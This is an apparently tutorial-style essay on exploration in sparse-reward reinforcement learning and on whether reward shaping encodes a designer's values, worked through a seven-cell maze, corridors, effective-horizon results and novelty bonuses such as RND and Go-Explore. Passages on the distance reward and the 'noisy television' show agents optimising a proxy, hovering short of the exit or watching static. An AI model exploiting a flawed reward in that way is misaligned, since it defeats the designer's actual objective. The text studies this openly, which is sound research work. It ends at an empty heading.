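# Exploration with sparse rewards, and whether reward shaping encodes the designer's values

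## Rewards, goals and the question about designer values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is often zero. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, without anyone showing the agent the right action. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

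Reinforcement learning is difficult when rewards are rare. An agent that has never received a reward has almost nothing to learn from, and it may have to search an enormous number of situations before it finds one. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds small extra rewards for apparent progress. Critics object that an agent trained on such hints merely acts out the preferences of the person who wrote them. Whether they are right depends on what rewards do in training and what the objection means, and a very small example helps clarify both.

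### A robot in a maze

Farama Foundation's *Point Maze*, a set of simulated mazes for testing learning algorithms, includes one shaped like a U lying on its side. It has seven open cells, with three across the top, three across the bottom, and one on the right that joins the two rows. In the original, small pushes roll a ball through the maze. In the simplified version used here, a robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays where it is when it hits a wall. It starts at the left end of the top row, and the exit is two cells below, at the left end of the bottom row, with a wall in between. Stepping into the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step gives a reward of 0.

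A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, here a cell, and the *state space* is the set of all states. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Both "right along the top, down, then left" and "pick a direction at random" are policies. A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, consists of the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each such transition and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot in the top right corner has the same options whether it took two steps or two hundred to get there.

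Training aims at a high *return*, which is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, give the usual formula. With r₁ for the first reward, r₂ for the second and so on, it comes to

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

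The shortest route out takes six steps, so only the sixth reward is nonzero, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot takes twenty steps to get out, the return is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. With γ = 1, both returns are 1, so the robot has no incentive to take the quicker route. Even with a single reward in the maze, the designer has to decide how much speed matters when choosing γ.

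The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For a robot that takes the shortest route, it rises from 0.59 at the start to 1 in the cell before the exit. For a robot that drives into the nearest wall forever, it is 0 everywhere. This technical sense of "value" differs from the one in the critics' objection, where values are what a person cares about.

### Sparse, dense and absent reward

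In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) note that only a handful of the studies that discuss sparse reward define it. They propose measuring the share of all possible transitions that give more than the ordinary base reward, and they call reward sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. The robot has four moves in each of six cells, and one of these 24 transitions gives the higher reward, so the share is about 4 per cent. In a maze with a thousand cells besides the exit, and one way into it, the share would be 1 in 4,000. The definition can rank tasks by sparsity, but it sets no threshold for calling a task sparse.

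A reward can be sparse even if its base value isn't zero. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the agent gets −1 for every step short of the goal and 0 at the goal. The agent receives a reward at every step, but any two failed runs of the same length have the same total.

A dense reward varies across most of the state space. Farama's maze has a dense option that gives a reward of e⁻ᵈ at each step, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal. The numbers for the U-shaped maze, with distance measured in cell widths, are as follows.

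| Cell, in order along the route | Steps left | Straight-line distance | Exit reward on arrival | Distance reward on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Top middle | 5 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Top right | 4 | 2.83 | 0 | 0.059 |
| Joining cell | 3 | 2.24 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Bottom middle | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Exit | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 1.000 |

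The distance reward drops over the first two steps of the only way out and does not exceed its starting value until the fifth step. A robot that always took the best immediate reward would never leave its starting cell.

If the designer removes the exit reward without replacing it, the robot receives no reward. It can still wander and record what it sees, but no signal distinguishes getting out from staying in.

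How often an agent receives reward is a poor measure of how hard a task is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small task with 101 transitions, three of which gave a reward, and then disabled up to four of the unrewarded ones. This raised the share of rewarded transitions from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often.

### What the robot trains on, and what the designer wants

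The payment of 1 at the exit is the *task reward*: it defines the task before anybody adds anything to help learning. A *shaping reward* is a reward the designer adds to guide learning, say 0.1 for every step that brings the robot nearer the exit and −0.1 for every step away. For mazes Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a hint built on Manhattan distance, which counts cells across plus cells down. (In the U it misleads over the same two steps as the straight line does.)

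An *intrinsic reward* is one the agent computes from its own experience, without reference to the task. The simplest kind that Molinghen and Lenaerts describe counts the visits to each state and gives a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. The *training reward* is the sum of the task reward, the hint and the intrinsic reward. Suppose the novelty bonus is 0.5 divided by the number of visits. When the robot first steps from the start into the top middle cell, it gets 0 for the task, −0.1 from the hint and 0.5 for novelty, a total of 0.4. On the tenth visit from the same side, the total is −0.05. In the ordinary setup, the learning algorithm uses the total regardless of where its parts came from.

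All of these are numbers in a program, whereas the *designer's objective* is what the designer wants to happen, whether or not any reward captures it. The designer of the maze wants the robot to get out, perhaps quickly or without scraping its paint. Suppose this designer uses the distance reward from the table as the whole training reward, with γ = 0.9 and runs that end only at the exit. A robot in the bottom middle cell can step out, collect 1 and end the run. Or it can keep pushing against the wall and collect 0.368 each time, which is worth about 3.7 in total after discounting. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay one step short of the exit. If the run continued after the exit, with a reward of 1 for every step spent there, the best policy would be to go to the exit and stay, so whether the training reward agrees with the designer's objective depends here on when runs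 end.

Several works model this gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses one reward function to represent the designer's preferences and another, a proxy, for the agent to optimize. The proxy only approximates the first function because the preferences are complex and hard to specify. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) also distinguishes the true reward from the proxy that the designer writes down, and treats the proxy as evidence from which a robot can infer the true reward.

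Both models assume that some reward function could capture what the designer wants. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when that holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between gambles over histories. They then prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can reproduce those preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness, for instance, requires preferring one of any two options or being indifferent between them, so someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates it. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The fifth axiom governs how much a preference between two histories may weaken when the same step comes before both. Bowling and colleagues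 also distinguish the case where the agent itself holds the goal from the case where a designer holds it and supplies a reward to a separate learner, which is the case that arguments about shaping concern.

### The dilemma

With the exit reward alone, the robot may never learn. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in tasks of this type, every unsuccessful attempt has the same total reward, so nothing guides the search until the agent first reaches a goal. Even then, the agent has to work out which of its steps helped it get there. A robot moving at random gets out of the seven-cell maze after only 84 steps on average, but in larger state spaces the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the length of the route.

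*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes an experiment showing how a model's initial performance affects its learning from sparse rewards. The researchers trained a model that solves puzzles by generating video, and rewarded it only for complete success. On mazes, which it already solved fairly often, its score rose from 66.1 to 72.9 over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining matching dots with paths that do not cross, its score only rose from 2.4 to 2.5 over the same number of steps. This is one comparison on two puzzles, and the researchers use it to support their own partial-credit reward, but the lack of progress on FlowFree is hard to explain except by the model's low initial score.

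Adding hints often gets learning started. But the designer has then told the robot something about how to behave, whereas the exit reward specified only what counts as success. According to the process-engineering survey, a reward based on distance makes learning easier, but it may also create false optima or bias the agent toward worse strategies. The starting cell of the U is one such false optimum for a robot that looks only one step ahead.

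Evidence in *SLOPE* (2026) suggests that intrinsic rewards are a poor substitute for a designer's hints on complex tasks. Two general-purpose exploration incentives did reasonably well on simple tasks such as poking a cube, but much worse as tasks grew more complex. This comparison deserves some caution because the paper proposes a rival shaping method. That method did significantly better when the researchers divided tasks into stages by hand and rewarded each stage than when it used the fully sparse reward. Another option is to restrict the form of the hint. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it is built from differences in a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

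### Three meanings of the objection

"Shaping encodes the designer's values" can mean that a person chose the numbers in the reward. For example, somebody decided that a step toward the exit earns 0.1, and that distance would count but battery use would not. One can check this claim by finding out where the reward came from. The hand-made stage rewards in the *SLOPE* experiments are an example, since researchers decided what the stages were.

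It can also be a claim about belief, that the rewards reflect the designer's opinion of how to succeed. A designer who rewards the robot for getting closer presumably thinks that getting closer is progress. Molinghen and Lenaerts describe reward shaping as extra reward based on domain knowledge. Such opinions can be true or false, since straight-line distance is a good guide in an open room but a bad one for the first two steps of the U. A designer can also have an opinion about which way the exit lies without caring which route the robot takes.

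The claim that reward shaping encodes the designer's values can also be about ends, meaning that the added rewards make the agent pursue what the designer prefers. Imagine a larger maze with two routes of equal length, one carpeted and one bare. The designer dislikes tyre marks on carpet and lays a trail of small rewards along the bare floor. The trail helps the robot find the exit and also steers it off the carpet. The designer's dislike of tyre marks is a preference that no fact about mazes could show to be mistaken. To check the claim about ends, researchers would compare the policies trained with and without the trail and ask whether the difference serves something the designer wants.

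The reward function alone does not always show which claim applies. A designer who has no feelings about carpet but thinks wheels grip better on bare floor might place the same rewards along the same route.

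## Why undirected search fails when reward is rare

Random movement soon gets the robot out of the seven-cell U. Other tasks also have one reward at the end of a short route, but random movement would need millions of steps or more to finish them. The difference depends mostly on how far a wrong move sets the agent back and whether the agent keeps a record of where it has been.

### Learning from zeros

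Many learning algorithms store a number for each action in each state. This number, the *Q-value*, estimates the return from taking that action and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. Q-learning, a classic algorithm of this kind, changes one Q-value after every step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state)

Here α (alpha) is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0 and the robot moves from the starting cell to the top middle cell. The reward, the old Q-value and the highest Q-value in the new cell are all 0, so the updated Q-value is also 0, whatever α and γ are. The same is true of every move that doesn't reach the exit, so after ten thousand steps without success, every Q-value is still 0. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which every Q-value stays at 0 until the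 agent first completes the one sequence of actions that leads to a reward.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After each *episode*, a run from start to finish, the simplest of these methods computes the change to the policy that would make the chosen actions more likely, then multiplies that change by the episode's return. A return of 0 therefore produces no change.

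A constant reward doesn't help. If every episode fails and returns −100, each one pushes the policy away from the actions it contained. These pushes cancel out on average because the probabilities of the four moves must add up to 1, so they can't all fall. Implementations usually subtract the average return from each episode's return before computing the update, which makes every push exactly zero.

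### Working out which steps earned the reward

Once the robot has got out, the algorithm still has to determine which of the robot's earlier actions helped it get out. Researchers call this *credit assignment*, and it is a separate problem from finding the reward.

Suppose the robot happens to take the direct route, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The last step raises the Q-value for moving left from the bottom middle cell to 1. The five earlier moves keep Q-values of 0 because the algorithm updated them while all Q-values were still 0. On a second direct run, moving left from the bottom right cell gets 0.9, and on a third, moving down from the joining cell gets 0.81. The starting cell doesn't get a nonzero Q-value, 0.59, until the sixth run. Many programs speed this up by storing old experience and learning from it repeatedly, but that experience must include at least one success.

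A simple policy-gradient method spreads credit too widely. If the robot bumps into walls thirty times before it gets out, and γ is 1, the return of 1 makes all thirty bumps more likely along with the useful moves. Bumps are more common in runs that hit the time limit, and moves toward the exit are more common in runs that succeed, but the algorithm has to average over many runs before this difference shows.

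With enough successes to compare, credit assignment is a statistical problem, and not necessarily a hard one. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compares a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correct action with one that gives the same total at the end of the episode. The paper's measure of difficulty, explained below, is equally low for both, because even if the agent acts at random after its first action, the final reward is higher on average when that first action was correct. But when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the measure rises to roughly its maximum. In these examples, the difficulty comes from having to find that one sequence, and delaying the reward adds almost nothing to it.

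### Twenty steps to a goal

An agent starts at position 0 of a corridor, and the goal is at position 20. At each position it has two actions, one of which moves it a step forward. Only reaching the goal gives a reward. Until then the agent has nothing to learn from, so it chooses each action with equal probability.

In the *reset corridor*, the wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Write E(n) for the expected number of steps to reach position n. The agent must first reach position n − 1, which takes E(n − 1) steps on average, and then toss the coin once more. Half the time the toss is wrong, and the agent needs another E(n) steps from the start. So

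E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which rearranges to E(n) = 2E(n − 1) + 2.

Since E(0) = 0, E(1) through E(4) are 2, 6, 14 and 30, and in general E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For the goal at position 20, E(20) = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 steps.

In the *step-back corridor*, the wrong action moves the agent back one position, or leaves it in place if it is already at the start wall. Write D(k) for the expected number of steps to get from position k to position k + 1. At the wall half of all tosses succeed, so D(0) = 2. Anywhere else, the agent tosses once, and half the time it lands on k − 1 and has to get back to k before it can move on:

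D(k) = 1 + ½[D(k − 1) + D(k)], which rearranges to D(k) = D(k − 1) + 2.

The twenty stages therefore take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40 steps, and their sum is 20 × 21 = 420.

| Steps to the goal | Expected time, reset corridor | Expected time, step-back corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 110 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 420 |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 1,640 |

The two corridors are equally sparse by Molinghen and Lenaerts' measure. Each has 20 positions besides the goal and two actions at each position, and one of these 40 transitions (2.5 per cent) gives a reward. The shortest route is also the same length in both. Yet the reset corridor takes about 5,000 times as long, so sparsity alone does not make a task hard. In the reset corridor, one mistake erases all the agent's progress, so it has to make twenty correct choices in a row.

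### Random exploration and combination locks

A learner is supposed to do better than choosing actions at random. A common rule, called *epsilon-greedy*, is to take a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon), such as 0.1, and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. The random actions give the agent a chance to discover something better than the action it currently rates highest.

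The epsilon-greedy rule only helps when some actions have higher Q-values than others. While all Q-values are zero, every action is tied. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in a task with two actions, an epsilon-greedy agent that starts from zeros chooses each with probability ½ until it sees a reward. In the reset corridor, the agent therefore needs the same two million steps as before.

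Theorists call such tasks *combination locks*, and Jin and colleagues trace them to at least a 1993 paper by Koenig and Simmons. In Jin and colleagues' version, an episode lasts H steps and the agent has A actions at each step. During the first half, one action keeps the agent in a special state, and any other action removes it for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect reward only if it is still in that state at the halfway point. The chance of this under random actions is at most 1 in A^(H/2). For 40-step episodes, that is 1 in 1,048,576 with two actions and about 1 in 1.1 trillion with four.

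Epsilon-greedy performs much worse in the combination lock than in simpler problems. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a 2023 theory text, compares the lock with a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines, and its choices don't affect the options or rewards in later rounds. The usual measure is *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. In bandit problems, the regret of epsilon-greedy grows with the number of rounds to the power ⅔, while that of better methods grows with the square root. Ignoring constants, this is a regret of 10,000 against 1,000 over a million rounds. In the combination lock, the regret of epsilon-greedy is exponential in the length of the episode.

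Undirected search can fail even when the state space is small. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) proves a lower bound on the number of episodes an epsilon-greedy learner needs in certain tasks, which can have as few as eight states and two actions.

Epsilon-greedy can be slower than tossing a coin if the agent prefers the wrong action. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies attackers who tamper with an agent's rewards, includes a chain of states where the preferred action leads away from the far end. The time to reach that end grows exponentially with the length of the chain, although a wrong move sets the agent back only one step. In the step-back corridor with ε = 0.1, an agent that prefers to go backwards moves forward only 5 per cent of the time. Its expected time to reach the end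 is about 4 × 10²⁵ steps, compared with 420 for coin-tossing. The distance reward in the U suggests that a badly chosen hint could have this effect without an attacker.

### Searching with a record

An agent in the reset corridor can do far better if it remembers where each action led and always heads for an action it hasn't tried. Suppose it picks the wrong action first at every position. At position k, the wrong action takes one step, walking back from the start takes k steps, and the correct action takes one more. Adding up k + 2 for positions 0 to 19 gives 230, so the agent reaches the goal in 230 steps without any hint about where it is. A random agent takes two million steps in the same corridor.

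Several well-known algorithms turn this idea into a general method. E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), published by Kearns and Singh in 2002, separates familiar states from unfamiliar ones and decides whether to collect reward or travel somewhere unfamiliar. R-max treats any action that the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward, an approach theorists call optimism. If the action turns out to be good, the agent gains by taking it, and if not, the agent learns to lower its estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, in tasks without randomness, R-max needs at most as many steps as the number of states times the number of actions times the length of an episode. For the reset corridor with 20-step episodes, that is 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 steps.

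Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus that shrinks with experience. In the version by Jin and colleagues, every Q-value starts at H, the highest possible return when each of the H steps gives a reward of at most 1. After the agent tries an action in a given state for the t-th time, the update includes a bonus proportional to 1/√t. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it explores because of the bonuses rather than by acting at random. Jin and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret grows only with the square root of the total number of steps, and that the regret of its best version is within a factor of about √H of the lowest any algorithm could achieve.

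A designer can introduce some optimism by accident. In the earlier arrangement, the agent gets −1 for each step short of the goal and 0 at the goal. If Q-values start at zero, the value of each action drops below zero once the agent tries it, so untried actions, still at zero, have the highest value. With a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, untried actions get no such advantage. A designer who wants the robot to get out could use either reward, and both favour speed when the discount factor is below 1, but a Q-learning agent searches quite differently under the two.

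The time these methods need is *polynomial* in the number of states, meaning that it grows like some fixed power of that number. This is much slower than exponential growth, but the number of states can itself be enormous. A maze with 1,000 cells has 1,000 states. If it also contains twenty switches that can each be on or off, it has about a billion. Images can have far more states. A picture of ten by ten black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Most of these would never occur in a real task, but nearly every image may still be new to an agent that counts visits to exact images.

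Even the best general-purpose exploration methods have to visit every state at least once in the worst case, and there may be far too many states to do so. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that this explains a gap between theory and practice. They observe that practitioners often skip such methods and write what they know about the task into the reward.

For some tasks, no exploration method helps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any learning algorithm, any number of actions and any episode length, there is a task without randomness in which the algorithm must try nearly half of all possible action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. With two actions and 20 steps, this means at least 10,485,740 steps. The result doesn't contradict the R-max bound, because the hard tasks can branch like a tree, with a separate state for every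 sequence of actions. A record of past visits then doesn't help the agent find the one rewarded branch. An agent can do better only if the task has structure to exploit or it receives outside information, such as a designer's hints.

### When random exploration works anyway

These bounds describe worst cases, and algorithms often do better in practice. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks in place of tables of Q-values or action probabilities, and its most common algorithms explore more or less at random. Yet they learn many tasks with an enormous number of possible action sequences. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a theory that could predict when this kind of exploration works or fails.

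Researchers built a collection of 155 tasks from standard benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen game benchmark and 33 on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The tasks had no randomness, 3 to 18 actions and episodes of 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state in each task, up to tens of millions, so the researchers could calculate the best policy exactly. They then trained two standard algorithms on each task for five million steps: PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method, and DQN (deep Q-network), a form of Q-learning. PPO found the best policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

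The researchers noticed that random play was often surprisingly informative. For each action, they calculated the average return if the agent took that action once and then acted at random until the end. In 104 of the 155 tasks, always picking the action with the highest average was an optimal policy. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks (77 per cent) but only 15 of the other 51 (29 per cent).

To turn this observation into a measure, they designed a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times to get an average. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. If the agent has A actions and an episode lasts H steps, the whole procedure takes

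H² × Aᵏ × m steps, which equals H² × A^(k + log_A m).

The exponent k + log_A m, for the best choice of k and m, is the *effective horizon*. Roughly, it measures how far ahead an agent must search exhaustively before random play gives it enough information to choose the next action. In the reset corridor with 20-step episodes, random play after a correct first action succeeds once in 2¹⁹ attempts, so m must be about that large and the effective horizon is about 20, the full length of the episode. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for that task is about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO solved it in about 329,000 and DQN in 40,000.

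The table compares the effective horizon with older ways of predicting difficulty. Rank correlation measures how well each bound orders the solved tasks by the number of steps the algorithm needed. Accuracy is the share of tasks for which the bound correctly predicts whether the algorithm succeeds.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
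|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Steps of planning needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The effective horizon is clearly the best of the five measures at ranking tasks. It is about as good a guide to how many steps PPO needs as DQN's results are. It is only slightly better at predicting whether DQN succeeds, at 0.86 against 0.85 for two of the other measures, and a guess that DQN always succeeds would be right 75 per cent of the time. Its predictions of the number of steps were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

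Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete list of states, which designers don't have for large tasks. The measure ignores generalization, a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. It also depends on the agent's starting policy, so an agent that begins with some skill, as language models do, can have a much shorter effective horizon than one that begins by acting at random.

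A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added randomness, which the original tasks lacked. Each of the 155 tasks now had a 25 per cent chance at every step of repeating the previous action. GORP, which memorizes a fixed sequence of actions, solved only 26 of them. The researchers replaced it with SQIRL, which also explores at random but trains a neural network to predict returns, so it can respond to states it has not encountered. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85 per cent of the tasks that both standard algorithms solved, and none that both failed to solve.

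This makes it more plausible that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reason as SQIRL, which is that random play already contains enough information about which action is better. It isn't proof, since the same tasks can be easy for all three algorithms even if they learn in different ways. The researchers also tuned SQIRL separately for each task, and they present it as a tool for understanding the other algorithms more than as a competitor.

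### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, is the best-known example of a task where random play gives almost no information. The player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid. To earn the first points, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and across to another platform, climb down again, get past a rolling skull and climb up to a key. An explorer who falls too far or touches the skull loses a life and is sent back, much as in the reset corridor.

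In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network in *Nature*. It learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score, and it reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on more than half of them. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored zero, the same as random play. It explored using the epsilon-greedy rule, and it had no points to learn from unless it collected the first key.

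The collection of 155 tasks includes a 15-step version of the game. With 18 actions available at each step, there are about 7 × 10¹⁸ possible action sequences. PPO and DQN failed to find the best policy in five million steps, and GORP failed even with 100 million. But all those sequences lead to only about 8,500 different states. For R-max, which keeps track of its visits, the bound is therefore only 2.3 million steps, less than half the number that PPO and DQN used.

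That advantage depends on having few enough states to count. Laidlaw and colleagues found it impractical to list the states of full-length Atari games at all. Later agents have scored far above zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, still describe it as a standard stress test for exploration, along with another Atari game, *Pitfall!*

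## Exploring without a task reward

An agent that has never scored a point can still learn from its own experience. A program can track which states the agent has visited and how well it predicts what happens next, then steer it toward whatever is less familiar. Some methods turn unfamiliarity into an intrinsic reward and train the agent on it. Others use it to choose where to start exploring next, and train a policy only after the search is over. Both approaches have got much further than random play in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but both still depend on a designer's decisions.

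### Counting visits

A bonus for rarely visited states often takes the following form, with N(s) for the number of visits to state s:

training reward = task reward + β/√N(s),

where β (beta) sets the size of the bonus. If β is 0.1, the first visit to a cell earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, note that such bonuses do not scale to large state spaces. With game screens, for example, almost every count is 1, so the bonus hardly varies.

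In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate called a *pseudo-count*. Their method trains a density model, which assigns each image a probability according to how closely it resembles earlier images. Let ρ (rho) be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the image had appeared N times among n images, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

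pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988/0.002, or about 5. The agent then gets roughly the bonus for a fifth visit, even if that exact image has never appeared before.

Coin Flip Networks, which Bagaria and colleagues use, get a similar estimate without a density model. Whenever the agent sees a state, the program tosses a coin, scores it +1 or −1, and trains a neural network to predict the score from the state. The network's best prediction for a state is the average of that state's tosses so far. After N tosses, the expected square of that average is 1/N, so the size of the prediction indicates how often the agent has visited the state. In practice, the program tosses many coins per visit to reduce noise.

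### Prediction error and the noisy television

Prediction error is another way to measure unfamiliarity. A network learns to predict the next screen, or a summary of it, from the current screen and the action. The agent's bonus is the size of the error. In rooms the agent has visited often, the predictions are good and the bonus is small.

*Random network distillation* (RND) uses a simpler prediction problem. The program creates a neural network f with random weights and never changes it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the output of f on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is

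‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²,

the squared distance between the two outputs. The output of f has no meaning in itself. But f̂ can only match it on screens that resemble those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the screen is new. RND scored 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the original deep Q-network had scored zero.

Prediction error has a well-known weakness, the *noisy-television problem*. Static on a screen stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so an agent rewarded for prediction error may keep watching instead of exploring. Suppose the starting cell of the U has a television that gives a bonus of 0.1 per step, and the bonuses in all other cells have faded to zero. With γ = 0.9, staying put forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while leaving by the shortest route is worth 0.59. The best policy under this training reward is therefore to watch television, and the same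 is true for any permanent bonus above 0.059. Count-based bonuses have the same problem if every pattern of static registers as a new state.

Most remedies are designed to separate what the agent hasn't learned yet from what is unpredictable. The intrinsic curiosity module, which Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, trains a network to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it. The bonus then counts only errors in predicting the features that help with this inference, so static that no action affects shouldn't add to it. But the method doesn't filter out noise that the agent can trigger. In a 2019 study, Burda, Edwards and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Curious agents then learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

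Pathak and colleagues later trained several networks and based the bonus on how much their predictions differed. The predictions differ for a room that none of the networks has trained on, but after training on enough static, the networks all predict the same average grey. Other researchers estimate how much of the prediction error comes from randomness and subtract it. RND avoids part of the problem because it predicts a fixed function of the current screen rather than an uncertain future, but Mhammedi and Cohan warn that it can keep assigning high novelty to random images.

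Even a bonus that fades can interfere with learning while it lasts. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, note that an agent may fail to recognize that it has completed the task if large or changing bonuses obscure the task reward. Their algorithm keeps the bonuses separate from the task reward by making several copies of the main policy and training each for a few updates (five in their experiments) on a different intrinsic reward. It then calculates which change to the main policy would have led the copies to more *task* reward. This did better than the alternatives they tested in several sparse-reward environments, but it can only find an optimal policy that lies within a few such updates of some main policy.

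*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) says that intrinsic motivation is often a form of reward shaping, because it too can bias the agent toward worse policies. The television example supports this, and also shows that a reward can distort behaviour without expressing anyone's preference, since no designer wanted the robot to watch static.

### Returning before exploring

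An agent that follows novelty bonuses can lose track of a promising area. Suppose it explores the start of two corridors and then follows one to its end. By then the bonus near the second corridor's entrance may have faded, so nothing draws the agent back, although most of that corridor is unexplored. Researchers call this *detachment*. A related problem, *derailment*, occurs when random exploratory actions stop the agent from returning to a place it would explore from.

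Ecoffet and colleagues designed Go-Explore to avoid both. They introduced it in *Go-Explore* (2019) and developed it further in *First return, then explore* (2020). The program groups similar states into *cells* and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, with the best route to each. It repeatedly selects a cell, returns there, explores from there, and adds any new cells to the archive. In a simulator, it can return by restoring a saved state, so it can't take a wrong step on the way.

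Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, gives the rule for selecting a cell c. Its probability is proportional to

score(c) = M(c) × [Σₐ (wₐ/(vₐ(c) + ε₁)^pₐ + ε₂) + Σₙ wₙmₙ(c) + 1].

The three counts vₐ are how many times the agent has seen the cell, how many times the program has chosen it, and how many times the program has chosen it since it last led to anything new. The score falls as these counts grow. Each mₙ is 1 if a particular neighbouring cell is missing from the archive and 0 otherwise, so cells at the edge of the explored area score higher. M(c) depends on the game level, and the other symbols are constants that the designer sets.

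The archive makes a large difference in Carlson's benchmark of 189 small worlds. Within a million steps, Go-Explore found the goal in 152 of them, the policy-gradient method PPO in 3, and PPO with an RND bonus in 4. Go-Explore had an advantage because it could restore saved states, while the PPO agents had to start every episode from the beginning. Carlson's addition to Go-Explore, a bonus for cells that border an unvisited region surrounded by visited ones, raised its total to 167.

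Sotirchos and colleagues use the boundary of the explored area in a similar way, but without saved states. They measure a state's familiarity as N/(N + 1), where N is its number of visits in the agent's memory, and score a place by multiplying these values along the route to it. A route of five states with nine visits each scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The program ignores places that score above a threshold and picks a subgoal from the rest that is neither completely new nor very familiar. The agent heads for the subgoal, then for the main goal.

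### Skills, coverage and goals that come later

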